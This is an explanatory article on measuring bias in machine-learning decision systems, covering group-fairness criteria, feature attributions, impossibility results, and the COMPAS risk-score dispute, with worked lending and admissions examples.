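# What group-fairness criteria and accuracy scores can and cannot reveal about bias in AI systems

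## What the standard measures count

Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview and who counts as a high risk. To test such a system for bias, a tester usually divides the people in a test set by race, sex or a similar characteristic, computes a rate for each group and compares the results. The usual measures are approval rates, error rates and accuracy, which is the share of cases the system gets right.

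Interest in these comparisons grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. ProPublica reported that Black offenders who did not reoffend were twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that several later papers disputed the charge of bias. Much of the research since then has been about which rates a tester should compare.

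All of these rates describe a system's outputs. Two systems can produce the same rates while relying on different facts about the people they assess, so researchers also study how a system uses its inputs. A lending example can introduce the few terms that both lines of research share.

### Four kinds of decision

A classifier is a program that uses facts about a case to assign it to a category. A lender's classifier might use an applicant's income, debts and payment history as its inputs, or features, written X. The true label, Y, is what the lender wants to predict. It is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. The classifier's decision, Ŷ, is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. Many classifiers first compute a score, R, and approve everyone above a threshold.

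The protected attribute, A, is the characteristic by which the tester groups people. It may or may not be one of the model's inputs. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call the old and intuitive remedy of withholding it from the model ineffective, because the model can often predict it from other features. A feature that carries information about the protected attribute is called a proxy.

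Comparing Ŷ with Y gives four possible results, and a table of how often each occurs is a confusion matrix. Suppose that a lender tests its classifier on two groups of 100 applicants. In each group 50 people would repay. The model approves 50 people in each group, and 40 of those 50 repay. Both groups then have the same matrix:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 50 |
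| Rejected | 10 false negatives (FN) | 40 true negatives (TN) | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The example assumes the lender knows whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A real lender never learns this, so it could not fill in the second row so easily.

### From counts to criteria

Aggregate accuracy is the share of correct decisions over the whole test set, (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). Here it is 160 out of 200, or 0.8. The calculation does not use the protected attribute.

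A group-fairness criterion brings the attribute in, by requiring that some statistic of the outputs be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires that the model's outputs have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions this means equal approval rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that the lender approves a member of group 1. The lender approves 50 of 100 people in each group, so both sides equal 0.5 and demographic parity holds.

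The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a single number by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. In the lending example it is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit, so the ratio is 67/90, or 74%. The employee selection guidelines in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024) treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) as a sign of adverse impact. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has since sent a proposal to rescind those guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Machine-learning papers often use the four-fifths threshold as a general test of fairness. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, rejects this practice and says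 the rule has no validity outside US federal employment law.

Demographic parity ignores the true label. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, takes it into account. Among people who would repay, each group should have the same chance of approval:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 2)

This probability is the true-positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), which is 40/50 = 0.8 in both groups. Equalized odds also requires the false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), to be equal. This is the share of eventual defaulters whom the model approves, and it is 10/50 = 0.2 in both groups. The model therefore satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

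Calibration concerns scores. A score is calibrated across groups if it corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in each of them:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = 2), for every score r

Among applicants with a score of 0.7, for example, the same fraction of each group should repay. Barr and colleagues use a stricter version, in which that fraction must also match the score, so that 70% of them repay. If the lender's model gave every approved applicant a score of 0.8 and every rejected applicant 0.2, it would meet even the stricter version, because 40 of the 50 people with the higher score repay and 10 of the 50 with the lower score would have repaid.

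These criteria dominate current practice. Barr and colleagues reviewed 21 studies from January 2023 to March 2024 that measured the fairness of a machine-learning model. Equal opportunity appeared in 11, demographic parity in 10, equalized odds in 8 and calibration in 2. None used a measure that compares similar individuals or one that models causes. Barr and colleagues attribute the popularity of the top three to convenience, since anyone with a confusion matrix can compute them.

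### How the same model can pass and fail

The lending example passes every test because its two groups are identical. A model that applies a much stricter standard to group 2 might approve only 30 people there, all of whom repay, and reject the other 70, of whom 20 would have repaid.

| Statistic | Formula | Group 1 | Group 2 before | Group 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | (TP + FP) / all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
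| True-positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Repayment among the approved | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is unchanged, both overall and within group 2. The model still makes 20 mistakes per 100 applicants, but in group 2 every mistake now rejects someone who would have repaid. Good borrowers in group 2 are twice as likely to be rejected as those in group 1 (40% against 20%), and the impact ratio has dropped to 0.6. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it doesn't change when one kind replaces the other.

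Aggregate accuracy can also hide poor performance on a small group. If a test set contains 900 people from one group and 100 from another, a model that is right about 95% of the first group and 50% of the second has an aggregate accuracy of 90.5%, even though its decisions about the second group are no better than coin tosses. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would expose this failure, but not the shift in the lending table.

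Demographic parity can also miss disparities, because it compares selection rates without considering qualifications. Google's *Fairness*, a teaching module for developers, describes a university that admits 16 of 80 majority applicants and 4 of 20 minority applicants. Both rates are 20%, so the university satisfies demographic parity. But 35 of the majority applicants and 15 of the minority applicants are qualified. A qualified majority applicant therefore has a 46% chance of admission (16 of 35) and a qualified minority applicant a 27% chance (4 of 15), which violates equal opportunity.

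The underlying difficulty is a difference in base rates, meaning how common the true outcome is in each group. In Google's example, 44% of the majority applicants are qualified, against 75% of the minority applicants. When base rates differ, even a classifier that makes no mistakes violates demographic parity, because its selection rates match the base rates. With an imperfect classifier, the share of approved applicants who repay can also differ between groups. If only 30 people in group 2 of the original lending example would repay, and the model keeps its true-positive rate of 0.8 and its false-positive rate of 0.2, it approves 24 good borrowers and 14 bad ones. Equalized odds still holds exactly, but the approval rate in group 2 is 0.38, which gives an impact ratio of 0.76, and only 63% of the approved applicants in that group repay, against 80% in group 1. The online chapter *Group Fairness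 Metrics* gives the general result that, with unequal base rates and imperfect but informative predictions, no two of demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration can normally hold together.

The same chapter uses a simple classifier and invented hiring data to show how much the measures can disagree. The model selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.48, far below four-fifths. The model also fails equal opportunity, because it wrongly rejects 19% of suitable men, 26% of suitable women and 36% of suitable non-binary applicants. Yet between 77% and 82% of those it selects in each group were suitable, so by this measure it looks even-handed. Judging by the published rates, the test set held only 14 suitable non-binary applicants, of whom the model rejected five, so one or two different decisions would have changed that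 group's error rate considerably.

"Suitable" in this data set means that the employer hired the person. The true label is therefore a human decision, and if the employer favoured men, a model with equal error rates would reproduce that preference equally accurately for men and women. Fairlearn cautions that both equalized odds and equal opportunity rely on labels that may be of little use when the historical data are biased. Demographic parity avoids this problem because it does not use labels, but it also ignores real differences in qualification.

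Results also depend on how finely a tester divides the data. Barr and colleagues cite overall acceptance rates of 44.3% for men and 34.6% for women in a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Women had applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter. According to Fairlearn, the department-level data showed bias against women in four of 85 departments and against men in six. The overall gap was real, but it was weak evidence of how admissions committees had judged applicants. Barr and colleagues add that equal rates within departments do not remove inequality in who gets access to the preferred programmes.

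The standard measures are all what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of the prediction (or score), the true label and the protected attribute. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, that distribution amounts to eight numbers, the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group. The measures don't use the inputs X or the formula by which the model combines them. Hardt and colleagues chose this restriction because outsiders often cannot see a model's formula or its training data. They also wanted to avoid the interpretation or causal assumptions needed to judge individual features. An auditor can therefore run an oblivious test on a commercial credit score without the vendor's help.

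### Two meanings of bias

In everyday use and in much of the research, a biased system is one with unequal outcomes, such as rejecting one group more often or making more mistakes about its members. "Bias" can also refer to how a system reaches its outputs. A lender's model might judge one group mainly on income and another mainly on postcode. This is an input-use imbalance, meaning that the inputs that drive a model's outputs, or how strongly they do so, differ systematically between groups. Such an imbalance may or may not affect approval rates.

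An international definition of bias covers both unequal decisions and differences in the information a model uses about each group. In a technical report on bias in AI systems, the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) define bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others. A note extends "treatment" to any kind of action, including "perception, observation, representation, prediction or decision". Unequal approval rates are differences in decision. A model that takes account of different facts for different groups treats them differently at an earlier stage, in the information it extracts about each person and how it represents that information, even if approval rates are equal. ISO/IEC applies the word "bias" chiefly to a system's inputs and building blocks, and reserves "unfairness" for its outcomes and their effect on society.

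Bias under this broad definition is not always unfair. ISO/IEC accepts that a classifier has to treat some cases differently from others in order to work. In one of the report's examples, a university hires mostly people with the relevant qualifications, which is biased in their favour but can still be fair. A policy of rejecting everybody would be unbiased but unfair to qualified candidates. It would also satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds, because approval rates and error rates would be the same in all groups.

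Unequal use of inputs can also have an innocent explanation. ISO/IEC notes that the features that are highly informative about one group may differ from those that are highly informative about another. Years of credit history might predict repayment well for people who have always lived in a country, while rent payments might work better for recent immigrants. A model that relied on different inputs for the two groups could then be more accurate for both. Conversely, a single rule for everyone can do harm. ISO/IEC gives the example of a résumé-review system that rewards years of continuous service, which disadvantages people returning from caring for relatives. A tester should therefore explain an imbalance in input use before calling it a fault.

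The ISO/IEC report lists equalized odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and equal false-positive rates, which are the familiar formulas for measuring bias. The tester chooses an allowable gap between groups in advance and checks whether the results fall within it. The report acknowledges that its broad notion of bias does not correspond one-to-one with the statistical metrics. Measuring how a system uses its inputs requires a different kind of metric.

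### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

A feature attribution is a number showing how much one input feature raised or lowered one prediction. The most common kind is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. In machine learning, the features take the place of the participants.

Take a lender whose model computes a credit score from two features:

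score = 20 + income in thousands of dollars − 10 × missed payments

The model is additive, so each feature contributes a term that does not depend on the other feature. An applicant with an income of 60 and one missed payment scores 20 + 60 − 10 = 70. To calculate how much each feature contributed, the analyst needs a baseline. Here, the baseline is the average applicant, who has an income of 40 and two missed payments and scores 20 + 40 − 20 = 40. The attributions must account for the 30-point difference between the two scores.

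The calculation starts from the average applicant and switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time. Changing income from 40 to 60 raises the score from 40 to 60, a contribution of +20. Changing missed payments from two to one then raises it from 60 to 70, or +10. In the reverse order, missed payments raise the score from 40 to 50 and income raises it from 50 to 70, so each feature's contribution is the same. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, which is +20 for income and +10 for missed payments.

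The order matters once features interact. Suppose the lender adds a 20-point bonus for applicants with an income of at least 60 and no more than one missed payment. The applicant now scores 90, while the baseline stays at 40. If income changes first, it contributes 20, and the change in missed payments then contributes 30 because the applicant now qualifies for the bonus. If missed payments change first, they contribute 10 and income contributes 40. Averaging gives income (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 and missed payments (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, so the two features share the bonus equally.

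For any number of features, write v(S) for the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The Shapley value of feature i is the average, over all orders, of v(S with i) − v(S), where S contains the features that come before i in the order. Each order is a path from the baseline to the applicant's own prediction, and the steps along a path add up to the distance between its ends. Hence the rule that holds for every model:

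sum of the attributions = prediction − baseline prediction

It holds in both examples, since 20 + 10 = 70 − 40 and 30 + 20 = 90 − 40. Software often averages over a sample of real people instead of using one reference applicant. For an additive model like the first one, this gives the same result as using a reference applicant with the sample's average values.

The rule fixes the total, but the analyst chooses the baseline, and that choice can reverse a conclusion. For the model without the bonus, an analyst could instead compare the same applicant with the average *successful* applicant, who has an income of 60, no missed payments and a score of 80. Income now gets an attribution of 0 and missed payments get −10, which adds up to 70 − 80. The single missed payment counted in the applicant's favour against the first baseline but counts against the applicant here. Neither figure is a mistake,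 because the first helps explain why the applicant scored higher than the average applicant, and the second explains why the applicant scored lower than the average successful one.

The baseline matters even more for comparisons between groups. Suppose that average income is 50 in one group and 30 in another. Against a common baseline of 40, the average attribution to income is +10 in the first group and −10 in the second, an attribution disparity of 20 points. If the analyst instead measures each group against its own average, both average attributions are zero and the disparity disappears, although the model and the applicants are the same.

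A disparity measured against a common baseline still needs interpreting. This lender's model applies one formula to everyone, and the 20 points reflect a difference in the groups' incomes. A different model might score identical payment records differently, subtracting 10 points for a missed payment in one group and 20 in the other, perhaps through a proxy such as postcode. Both models can produce a gap in average attributions, so an analyst can tell them apart only by comparing applicants whose other features match.

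## Proofs: what output statistics cannot determine

Suppose the lender from the first example is choosing between two models. The first approves every applicant with a clean repayment record. The second does the same in group 1, but in group 2 it ignores repayment records and approves everyone who lives in certain postcodes. In each group, 40 of the 50 people who would repay have a clean record, as do 10 of the 50 who would default. In group 2, the chosen postcodes happen to be just as informative, because 40 of the 50 people who would repay live in them, as do 10 of the 50 who would default.

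Each model therefore approves 40 good borrowers and 10 bad ones in each group, matching the confusion matrix in the original example. A tester who compares the two models on approval rates, error rates or accuracy finds no difference.

The applicants in group 2 would notice one. If records and postcodes are unrelated among the good borrowers, and also among the bad ones, the group divides like this:

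| Group 2 applicants | Would repay | Would default | Record model | Postcode model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record, chosen postcode | 32 | 2 | Approves | Approves |
| Clean record, other postcode | 8 | 8 | Approves | Rejects |
| Poor record, chosen postcode | 8 | 8 | Rejects | Approves |
| Poor record, other postcode | 2 | 32 | Rejects | Rejects |

The models' decisions differ for 32 of the 100 people. The postcode model rejects 16 applicants with clean records because of where they live, eight of whom would have repaid. It also approves 16 applicants with poor records, eight of whom would repay, so the totals are the same.

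Switching to another group-fairness criterion would not help. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) expresses most of these criteria as linear or quadratic functions of the eight counts in two groups' confusion matrices. Equal repayment among the approved, for instance, requires TP₁ × FP₂ = TP₂ × FP₁, where the subscripts mark the groups. Two models with the same eight counts get the same result on every criterion of this form. To tell them apart, a tester needs more than the counts, such as each applicant's record, postcode and decision.

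### The same statistics from different causes

The loan example relies on a coincidence, since postcode has to be exactly as informative as repayment record. Hardt and colleagues make the point more generally by constructing two scenarios in which the score, the true label and the protected attribute have the same joint distribution, although most people would judge the score differently in each.

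Both scenarios have two groups of equal size, A = 1 and A = −1, and the label Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. In one scenario, the lender knows which languages an applicant speaks at home, and these reveal the applicant's group exactly (X₁ = A). It also has a measure of financial activity, X₂, which equals Y plus normally distributed noise and is related to the group only through Y. In this scenario, 88% of people with A = 1 repay, compared with 12% of people with A = −1. The most accurate score is R = X₁ + X₂, which adds a point for applicants with A = 1 and subtracts a point for applicants with A = −1. Hardt and colleagues liken this to profiling.

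In the other scenario the lender knows only the applicant's income, X₃. Incomes differ between the groups, but the probability of repayment depends on income alone. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) for someone with income x on a suitable scale. The most accurate score is R = X₃. Using income to predict repayment does not seem directly discriminatory.

The statistics agree because both scenarios have the same distribution of scores and the same odds of repayment at each score. In the language scenario, the score for a member of group a is a + Y + noise, so repayers' scores form a bell curve centred on a + 1 and defaulters' scores form one centred on a − 1. Hardt and colleagues give incomes in the other scenario exactly this distribution. In the language scenario, the odds that a member of group a repays start at e^(2a), and learning that the score is r multiplies them by e^(2(r − a)).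 The product is e^(2r), which does not depend on the group and matches the income scenario.

Any test that depends only on score, label and group must return the same result in both cases. The score R is calibrated across groups and violates equalized odds in both. But to correct the violation, a lender using language and financial activity would drop language and use X₂ alone, while a lender using income would have to use X₃ − A, which means scoring people with identical incomes differently according to their group.

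An auditor who can also see the inputs may still be unable to tell which causal story is true. Hardt and colleagues point out that one data set can contain all three features, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and that the data then fit either story. To tell the stories apart, the auditor has to know what the features mean or assume something about what causes what. The same limit applies to feature attributions, which describe how a model computes its output but not why a feature predicts the outcome.

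### Equal attributions imply equal outputs, but not the reverse

Feature attributions contain more information than outputs, because adding them up recovers the output. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) say that a model achieves "equal treatment" if its Shapley values, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute. They use the fact that these values add up to the output to prove that equal treatment guarantees demographic parity.

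If the attributions S₁, S₂, … have the same joint distribution in both groups, so does anything computed from them, including S₁ + S₂ + … + c, where c is the baseline prediction. Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the baseline, so this total is the prediction itself. The predictions therefore have the same distribution in both groups. The proof requires a single baseline for everyone. If an analyst measured each group against its own average, c would differ between groups and the conclusion would not follow.

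Therefore, a model that violates demographic parity must also have attributions that differ between groups. This makes equal treatment at least as strict as demographic parity, and it shares the drawback that even a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ.

The converse is false, and Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample using the model f = x₁ + x₂. In group 1, x₁ follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, while x₂ is spread evenly between −3 and −1. In group 2, the two features swap distributions. In both groups, the output is the sum of one value from each distribution, so its distribution is the same and demographic parity holds exactly.

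For an additive model like this one, each feature's attribution is its value minus its average. If the groups are equally large, the average of each feature over everyone is 0, which gives these results:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attribution to x₁ | +2 | −2 |
| Mean attribution to x₂ | −2 | +2 |
| Mean output | 0 | 0 |

If x₁ were a points score for income and x₂ a points score for repayment record, members of group 1 would gain as many points on income as they lost on repayment record, and the reverse would be true for members of group 2. These offsetting differences would not appear in a report on outputs.

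Mougan and colleagues subtract each feature's average within each group, so all four mean attributions in their version are zero. Their conclusion still holds because the distributions have different shapes. The attribution to x₁ follows a bell curve in group 1 but always lies between −1 and 1 in group 2, so anyone with an attribution of 1.5 must belong to group 1. Comparing only average attributions after centring the data this way would miss the difference. This is one reason to compare whole distributions, which Mougan and colleagues do by using a classifier to predict people's group from their attributions.

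The name "equal treatment" is too strong for this example. As with the lender's single formula for credit scores, the groups differ only in their inputs. Whether that difference matters depends on what x₁ and x₂ measure and whether they are good grounds for the decision, questions the mathematics does not cover.

Mougan and colleagues prove that checking only the attribution to the protected attribute works for linear models when all the features are independent of one another, but can fail otherwise. In their counterexample, x₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute is its square, so people belong to either group "1" or group "4". The model's output depends only on x₁, and the protected attribute gets an attribution of zero. Yet if the output is x₁ itself and a lender approves everyone above 1.5, half of group "4" gets a loan and nobody in group "1" does.

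### Measuring cancellation

In the example with the swapped features, two large attribution gaps cancel out. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, express this as an identity and propose a way to measure it. Their work concerns medical images. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, z₁ to z_D, and a final linear layer combines them into a score:

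s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D + b

The contribution of the k-th number is w_k z_k, so the contributions add up to s − b. Averages add up in the same way. Let Δ_k be the average of the k-th contribution in one group minus its average over everybody, and let Δ_out be the corresponding gap in the score. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, leaving

Δ_out = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_D

The output gap is thus the signed sum of the attribution gaps, and it cannot exceed the sum of their absolute sizes. Özbulak and colleagues define the cancellation ratio as

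C = 1 − |Δ_out| / (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_D|)

The measure uses averages computed separately for each true label, comparing, for example, women with malignant skin lesions against all patients with malignant lesions. This ties it to equalized odds. The example with the swapped features has no labels, so its calculation skips this step. For group 1, the attribution gaps are +2 and −2 and the output gap is 0, so C = 1 − 0/4 = 1, meaning that the attribution gaps cancel and hide the whole disparity.

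Gaps of +10 and −8 give an output gap of 2 and a ratio of 1 − 2/18, or about 0.89. Gaps of +10 and +8 give a ratio of 0 but an output gap of 18, which is much worse for the disadvantaged group. A low ratio is good only if the gaps themselves are small, so Özbulak and colleagues treat the ratio as a diagnostic and not as a criterion of fairness.

The identity for these contributions is exact only when the last layer is linear. Shapley values add up in the same way for any model, so they extend the identity to nonlinear last layers as long as both groups share a baseline.

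A less obvious weakness is that the result depends on how an analyst describes the inputs. An analyst could describe each person in the example by the sum of their two features, u = x₁ + x₂, and the difference, v = x₁ − x₂. The model's output is then u. The attribution to u has the same distribution in both groups and the attribution to v is always zero, so the attribution disparity disappears although the predictions are unchanged. This matters little when the inputs are things like income and repayment record, which people have reasons to consider separately, but it matters more for the internal numbers of a neural network, where many descriptions are equally valid and few of the numbers correspond to anything a person could name.

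### Adding groups and criteria to the checklist

Cancellation can also occur between groups of people. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each combination of race and sex, it produces these approvals:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
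| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The classifier rejects every Black woman and every white man, but a tester who compares approval rates only by race or only by sex finds 50% for both races or both sexes. If half the people in each combination of race and sex are qualified, the classifier also satisfies equal opportunity for race and for sex, since it approves half of the qualified people of each race and each sex. An employer that pools applications for several positions can hide disparities in the same way.

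Unlike the lender's choice between record and postcode, this problem can be solved using outputs alone, by counting the approvals in all four cells. But the number of cells doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes produce 1,024. Kearns and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, but that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in the worst case. They prove that this search is equivalent to a standard hard problem in machine learning, for which ordinary learning algorithms often find good solutions in practice. In an experiment on crime data, they trained classifiers that made useful predictions while keeping false-positive rates roughly equal across a very large family of subgroups, defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes.

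Testers cannot demand equality for every conceivable subgroup, though, so somebody has to decide which subgroups matter. As Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group consisting of exactly the people it misclassifies.

Masking of this kind also occurs in real data, where Kearns and colleagues report similar violations when they apply standard methods. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common techniques for making models fairer often satisfied their criterion for each attribute alone but substantially violated it for combinations of attributes.

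*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of satisfied criteria, however long, can rule out every difference between two groups. In the paper's framework, a criterion compares the average of some function of people's features in the two groups. Demographic parity is one such criterion, with a function that equals 1 for people the model approves and 0 for everyone else.

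For example, if everyone in one group earns 40, while half of the other group earns 30 and half earns 50, the groups satisfy a criterion that compares average income, because both averages are 40. They violate a criterion that compares the average of squared income, which is 1,600 in the first group and 1,700 in the second. A tester could add squared income to the list of criteria, but other pairs of income distributions agree on both averages and still differ. For the general proof, Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where each criterion corresponds to one direction. If the difference is at right angles to every direction on the list, all the listed criteria hold, but a criterion based on the direction of the difference fails. This remains true when base rates are equal.

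The theorem treats any difference between the groups' data as a potential source of unfairness, even in features that a model ignores. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which one of three features differs between groups but has a weight of zero in the model, so the outputs and attributions do not depend on the group even though the input data do. A short list of criteria can still be useful even though it cannot certify fairness perfectly. When Matsui Smola and Smola applied the most informative possible criteria to the COMPAS data, the first two left a difference too small to measure. However, those two were the directions in which the data varied most, and testers normally use other criteria.

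### Why some criterion usually fails

A system can satisfy a group-fairness criterion even if it uses its inputs unevenly. Violating a criterion does not necessarily mean that the system misuses its inputs, as the dispute over COMPAS illustrates.

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Besides the higher rate of false positives among Black defendants, it found that Black defendants who reoffended were about half as likely as white defendants who reoffended to have been labelled low-risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that about the same share of Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend, a property called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica pointed out that the scores were also calibrated.

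Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked these claims against records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS approximately satisfied calibration, and it satisfied predictive parity at every cut-off from 4 upwards on its ten-point scale. Its error rates also differed between groups across the range of cut-offs, so both sides had described the scores correctly.

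An equation connects the two sets of figures. Let p be the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of high-risk people who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be the false-positive and false-negative rates. The false positives number (1 − PPV) / PPV for each true positive, and true positives make up a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group. Dividing the false positives by the people who do not reoffend, a fraction 1 − p, gives

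FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The first factor is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were the same for both groups, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would still be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The false-negative rate for Black defendants was actually lower, which makes the last factor larger and widens the gap. Any program with equal predictive values would have unequal false-positive or false-negative rates on these data, whatever inputs it used.

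In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for scores. They consider three requirements: the score is calibrated in the stricter sense, matching the observed frequency in each group; people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups; and people who do not have the outcome also receive the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

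To see why, suppose that people with the outcome have an average score of h in both groups, and people without it have an average score of l. A group with base rate p then has an average score of ph + (1 − p)l. Calibration makes this average equal to p, so p(1 − h) = (1 − p)l. This equation can hold for two different values of p only if h = 1 and l = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

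With unequal base rates and imperfect predictions, then, a tester who applies enough criteria will always find a violation. Finding one is weak evidence that a model misuses its inputs, because a model that uses them impeccably would also fail. The size of a violation may still be informative. For yes-or-no decisions, a bound from Matsui Smola and Smola implies that

gap in approval rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

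Here the "larger gap in error rates" means the larger of the differences between groups in TPR and FPR. In the lending example where 50 people in group 1 and 30 in group 2 would repay, equalized odds holds, so the approval gap must be at least 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12. The approval rates are 0.50 and 0.38, so the gap equals this minimum. If the gap had been 0.30, unequal base rates would have explained less than half of it.

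### Accuracy and the total amount of unfairness

The impossibility theorems concern criteria that hold exactly. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, work out how violations trade off against one another when none of the criteria holds exactly. They assume that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome they prove that

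balance gap + calibration gap = mean squared error × [P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0)]

The balance gap is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. The calibration gap is the difference between their average outcomes among people with the same score. Both are weighted averages that give the most weight to outcomes or scores shared by many people from both groups. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between score and outcome. The last factor measures how unevenly the outcome is distributed between the groups, and is zero when base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

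The proof splits the covariance between outcome and group in two ways, by score and by outcome. Calibration in the whole population makes most of the terms cancel, leaving the two gaps on one side of the equation.

We can check this with the same lending example. The classifier becomes a score that is calibrated overall if each approved applicant receives the repayment rate among all the approved (64 of 88, or 0.73) and each rejected applicant receives the rate among all the rejected (16 of 112, or 0.14). The mean squared error is then 0.156. Group 1 contains 62.5% of the people who would repay and 41.7% of those who would default, a difference of 0.208. The total is 0.156 × 0.208 = 0.032. Equalized odds holds, so the balance gap is zero and the whole 0.032 comes from calibration. The score is miscalibrated within each group because approved applicants repay more often in group 1 than in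 group 2, and 20% of rejected applicants in group 1 would have repaid, against 10% in group 2.

An adjustment that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can reduce one gap only by increasing the other, while one that makes predictions worse increases total unfairness. On the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that the total shrank as they gave four kinds of model more features and the predictions improved. Standard methods for reducing one violation tended to increase another and raise the total.

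The balance and calibration gaps are signed sums, like the output gap of Özbulak and colleagues, so a disparity against one group can offset a disparity in its favour. A total near zero therefore does not prove that the individual disparities are small. The identity also does not distinguish errors by the inputs that produced them. Two models with the same mean squared error on the same population have the same total, even if one uses repayment records and the other uses postcodes.

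The close link between accuracy and fairness is specific to yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin construct a numerical outcome, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a score that records only which half of that range the outcome falls in. Group 1 makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, but group membership is random within each half. The score is calibrated and balanced, although the groups have different average outcomes and the score is far from perfect.

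### Unequal errors from a single standard

Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies the same threshold to all. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) traces this to differences in the groups' risk distributions, meaning the share of each group with a low, medium or high probability of the outcome.

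Suppose everyone in two groups has either a 20% or a 60% risk of reoffending, and a judge detains everyone above 50%. In the first group, half the people have the higher risk. For every 100 people, the judge detains 50, of whom 20 would not have reoffended, and releases 50, of whom 40 would not have reoffended. The false-positive rate is therefore 20/60, or 33%. In the second group, only 20 in 100 people have the higher risk. The judge detains 8 of the 72 people who would not have reoffended, a rate of 11%. The judge uses the same information and the same standard in both groups, but the first group's false-positive rate is three times the second's.

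Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that fairness depends on the decision threshold, which might be stricter for one group. Error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people whose risk was far from it. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether a group's false-positive rate is high because the group faced a stricter threshold or because it has more high-risk members.

A group's error rates can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose police begin arresting many people from one group for minor drug offences, and a risk model correctly rates them as unlikely to commit violence. The courts release them, so the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number who would not have reoffended grows. The group's false-positive rate therefore falls, although the new policy has arguably harmed the group.

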